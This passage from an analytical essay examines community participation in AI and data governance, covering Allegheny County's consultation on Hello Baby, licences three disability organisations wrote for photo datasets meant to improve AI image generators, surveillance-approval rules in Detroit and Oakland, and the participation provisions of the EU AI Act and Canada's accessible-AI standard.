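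The county later consulted families more directly about Hello Baby, a programme that uses data to identify families and offer them help. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) describes discussions from 2017 with groups that included families who had received prevention services. It states that "all input was incorporated into the development process." This is hard to believe literally, since parents, child-welfare workers and service providers are unlikely to have agreed about everything. A list of the suggestions the county rejected, with its reasons, would be more convincing.

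### Licences that communities write

A data licence gives a community some power after it has handed over its data. Choksi and colleagues helped the three organisations write licences for collections of 400 photographs each. The collections were meant to improve how AI image generators depict people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each organisation had a contract that paid for its time. The researchers explained copyright in a 90-minute webinar, then took each project lead through a worksheet on who could use the pictures and for what.

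All three started from a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the material if they credit the source and share their own version on the same terms. The three then added quite different conditions.

- An organisation in Kenya for people with visual impairments, many of them children, banned any modification of its pictures. People had previously turned photographs of disabled people into memes.
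- A second organisation allowed a wide range of uses, but banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.
- The organisation for people with dwarfism banned use by the media, for-profit companies, the entertainment industry and anyone working on pharmaceutical treatments. "We do not wish to be altered or changed," its licence explains.

The pharmaceutical ban came from the organisation's years of refusing requests to help market treatments, and an engineer would probably not have thought of it. The worksheet let the organisation turn that experience into a rule. The licences differ in ways that reflect what each organisation wanted, which is better evidence of participants' influence than a count of meetings.

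However, the conditions may not work well in practice. The standard licence permits people to modify the material and use it commercially, so a ban on either contradicts the licence unless another clause resolves the conflict. Banning for-profit companies would also keep the photographs from many of the firms that make image generators, although the project aimed to improve generated images. The organisation may reasonably prefer that outcome, but it can't have both full protection and wide influence.

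The project leads worried most about enforcement. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them. A small charity can't inspect a company's training data, and would struggle to pay for a lawsuit in another country. Choksi and colleagues present the licences as one tool among several, and suggest that the websites hosting datasets should record who accesses the data and handle complaints. The researchers didn't follow the licences long enough to find out whether anyone obeyed them.

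The term "community licences" also slightly overstates the communities' role. One project lead from each organisation made the final decisions, and only two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. Some people with dwarfism might want the medical research that their organisation's licence forbids. Before work on the licences began, the contracts already called for all three organisations to release their datasets openly. The organisations could set conditions on the release, but withholding the pictures would have gone against what the project had asked of them.

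### Vetoes and legal duties

A right to refuse is the strongest measure, and Pandey and Saxena think it has to exist before participation begins. They compare Allegheny with two cities' rules on police surveillance. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents objected for years, but the council voted to extend the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology. It made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

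Oakland, California, has a stronger system. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute its relative success to four conditions:

1. The law provides for a refusal before any particular proposal arises.
2. The reviewing body is independent of the agency it reviews.
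3. The agency has to justify the technology.
4. The agency has to report every year.

These are sensible conditions, but they come from a single city, and Pandey and Saxena don't describe a purchase that the commission stopped. The commission has no veto, and the council only has to consider its advice. Its nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had asked for. The right to review a system is much less useful if reviewers can't get the information they need.

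A veto can also go wrong when a few unrepresentative people hold it, or when its holders block something that would have helped others. Limiting the veto to specified failures, such as a voice assistant too often interrupting people who stutter, reduces this risk. But a limited veto wouldn't satisfy the Allegheny parents who object to the tool's existence. They would need a say before the county asked for proposals.

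National and international rules tend to protect the result more than the right to take part in decisions. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accessible to disabled people. Public bodies and some other organisations that use these systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which groups are likely to be affected. A recital, or explanatory passage, says they could involve representatives of those groups. But the provisions on risk management and impact assessment do not explicitly require this, as Bondre notes, citing research on the Act. An official could therefore complete an assessment of how software affects deaf applicants without speaking to any deaf people.

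Canada's national standard on accessible and equitable AI emphasizes involving disabled people throughout a system's life, but such a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A public agency could do that by writing the standard into its requests for proposals, so that bidders would have to budget for participation before the agency chose one.
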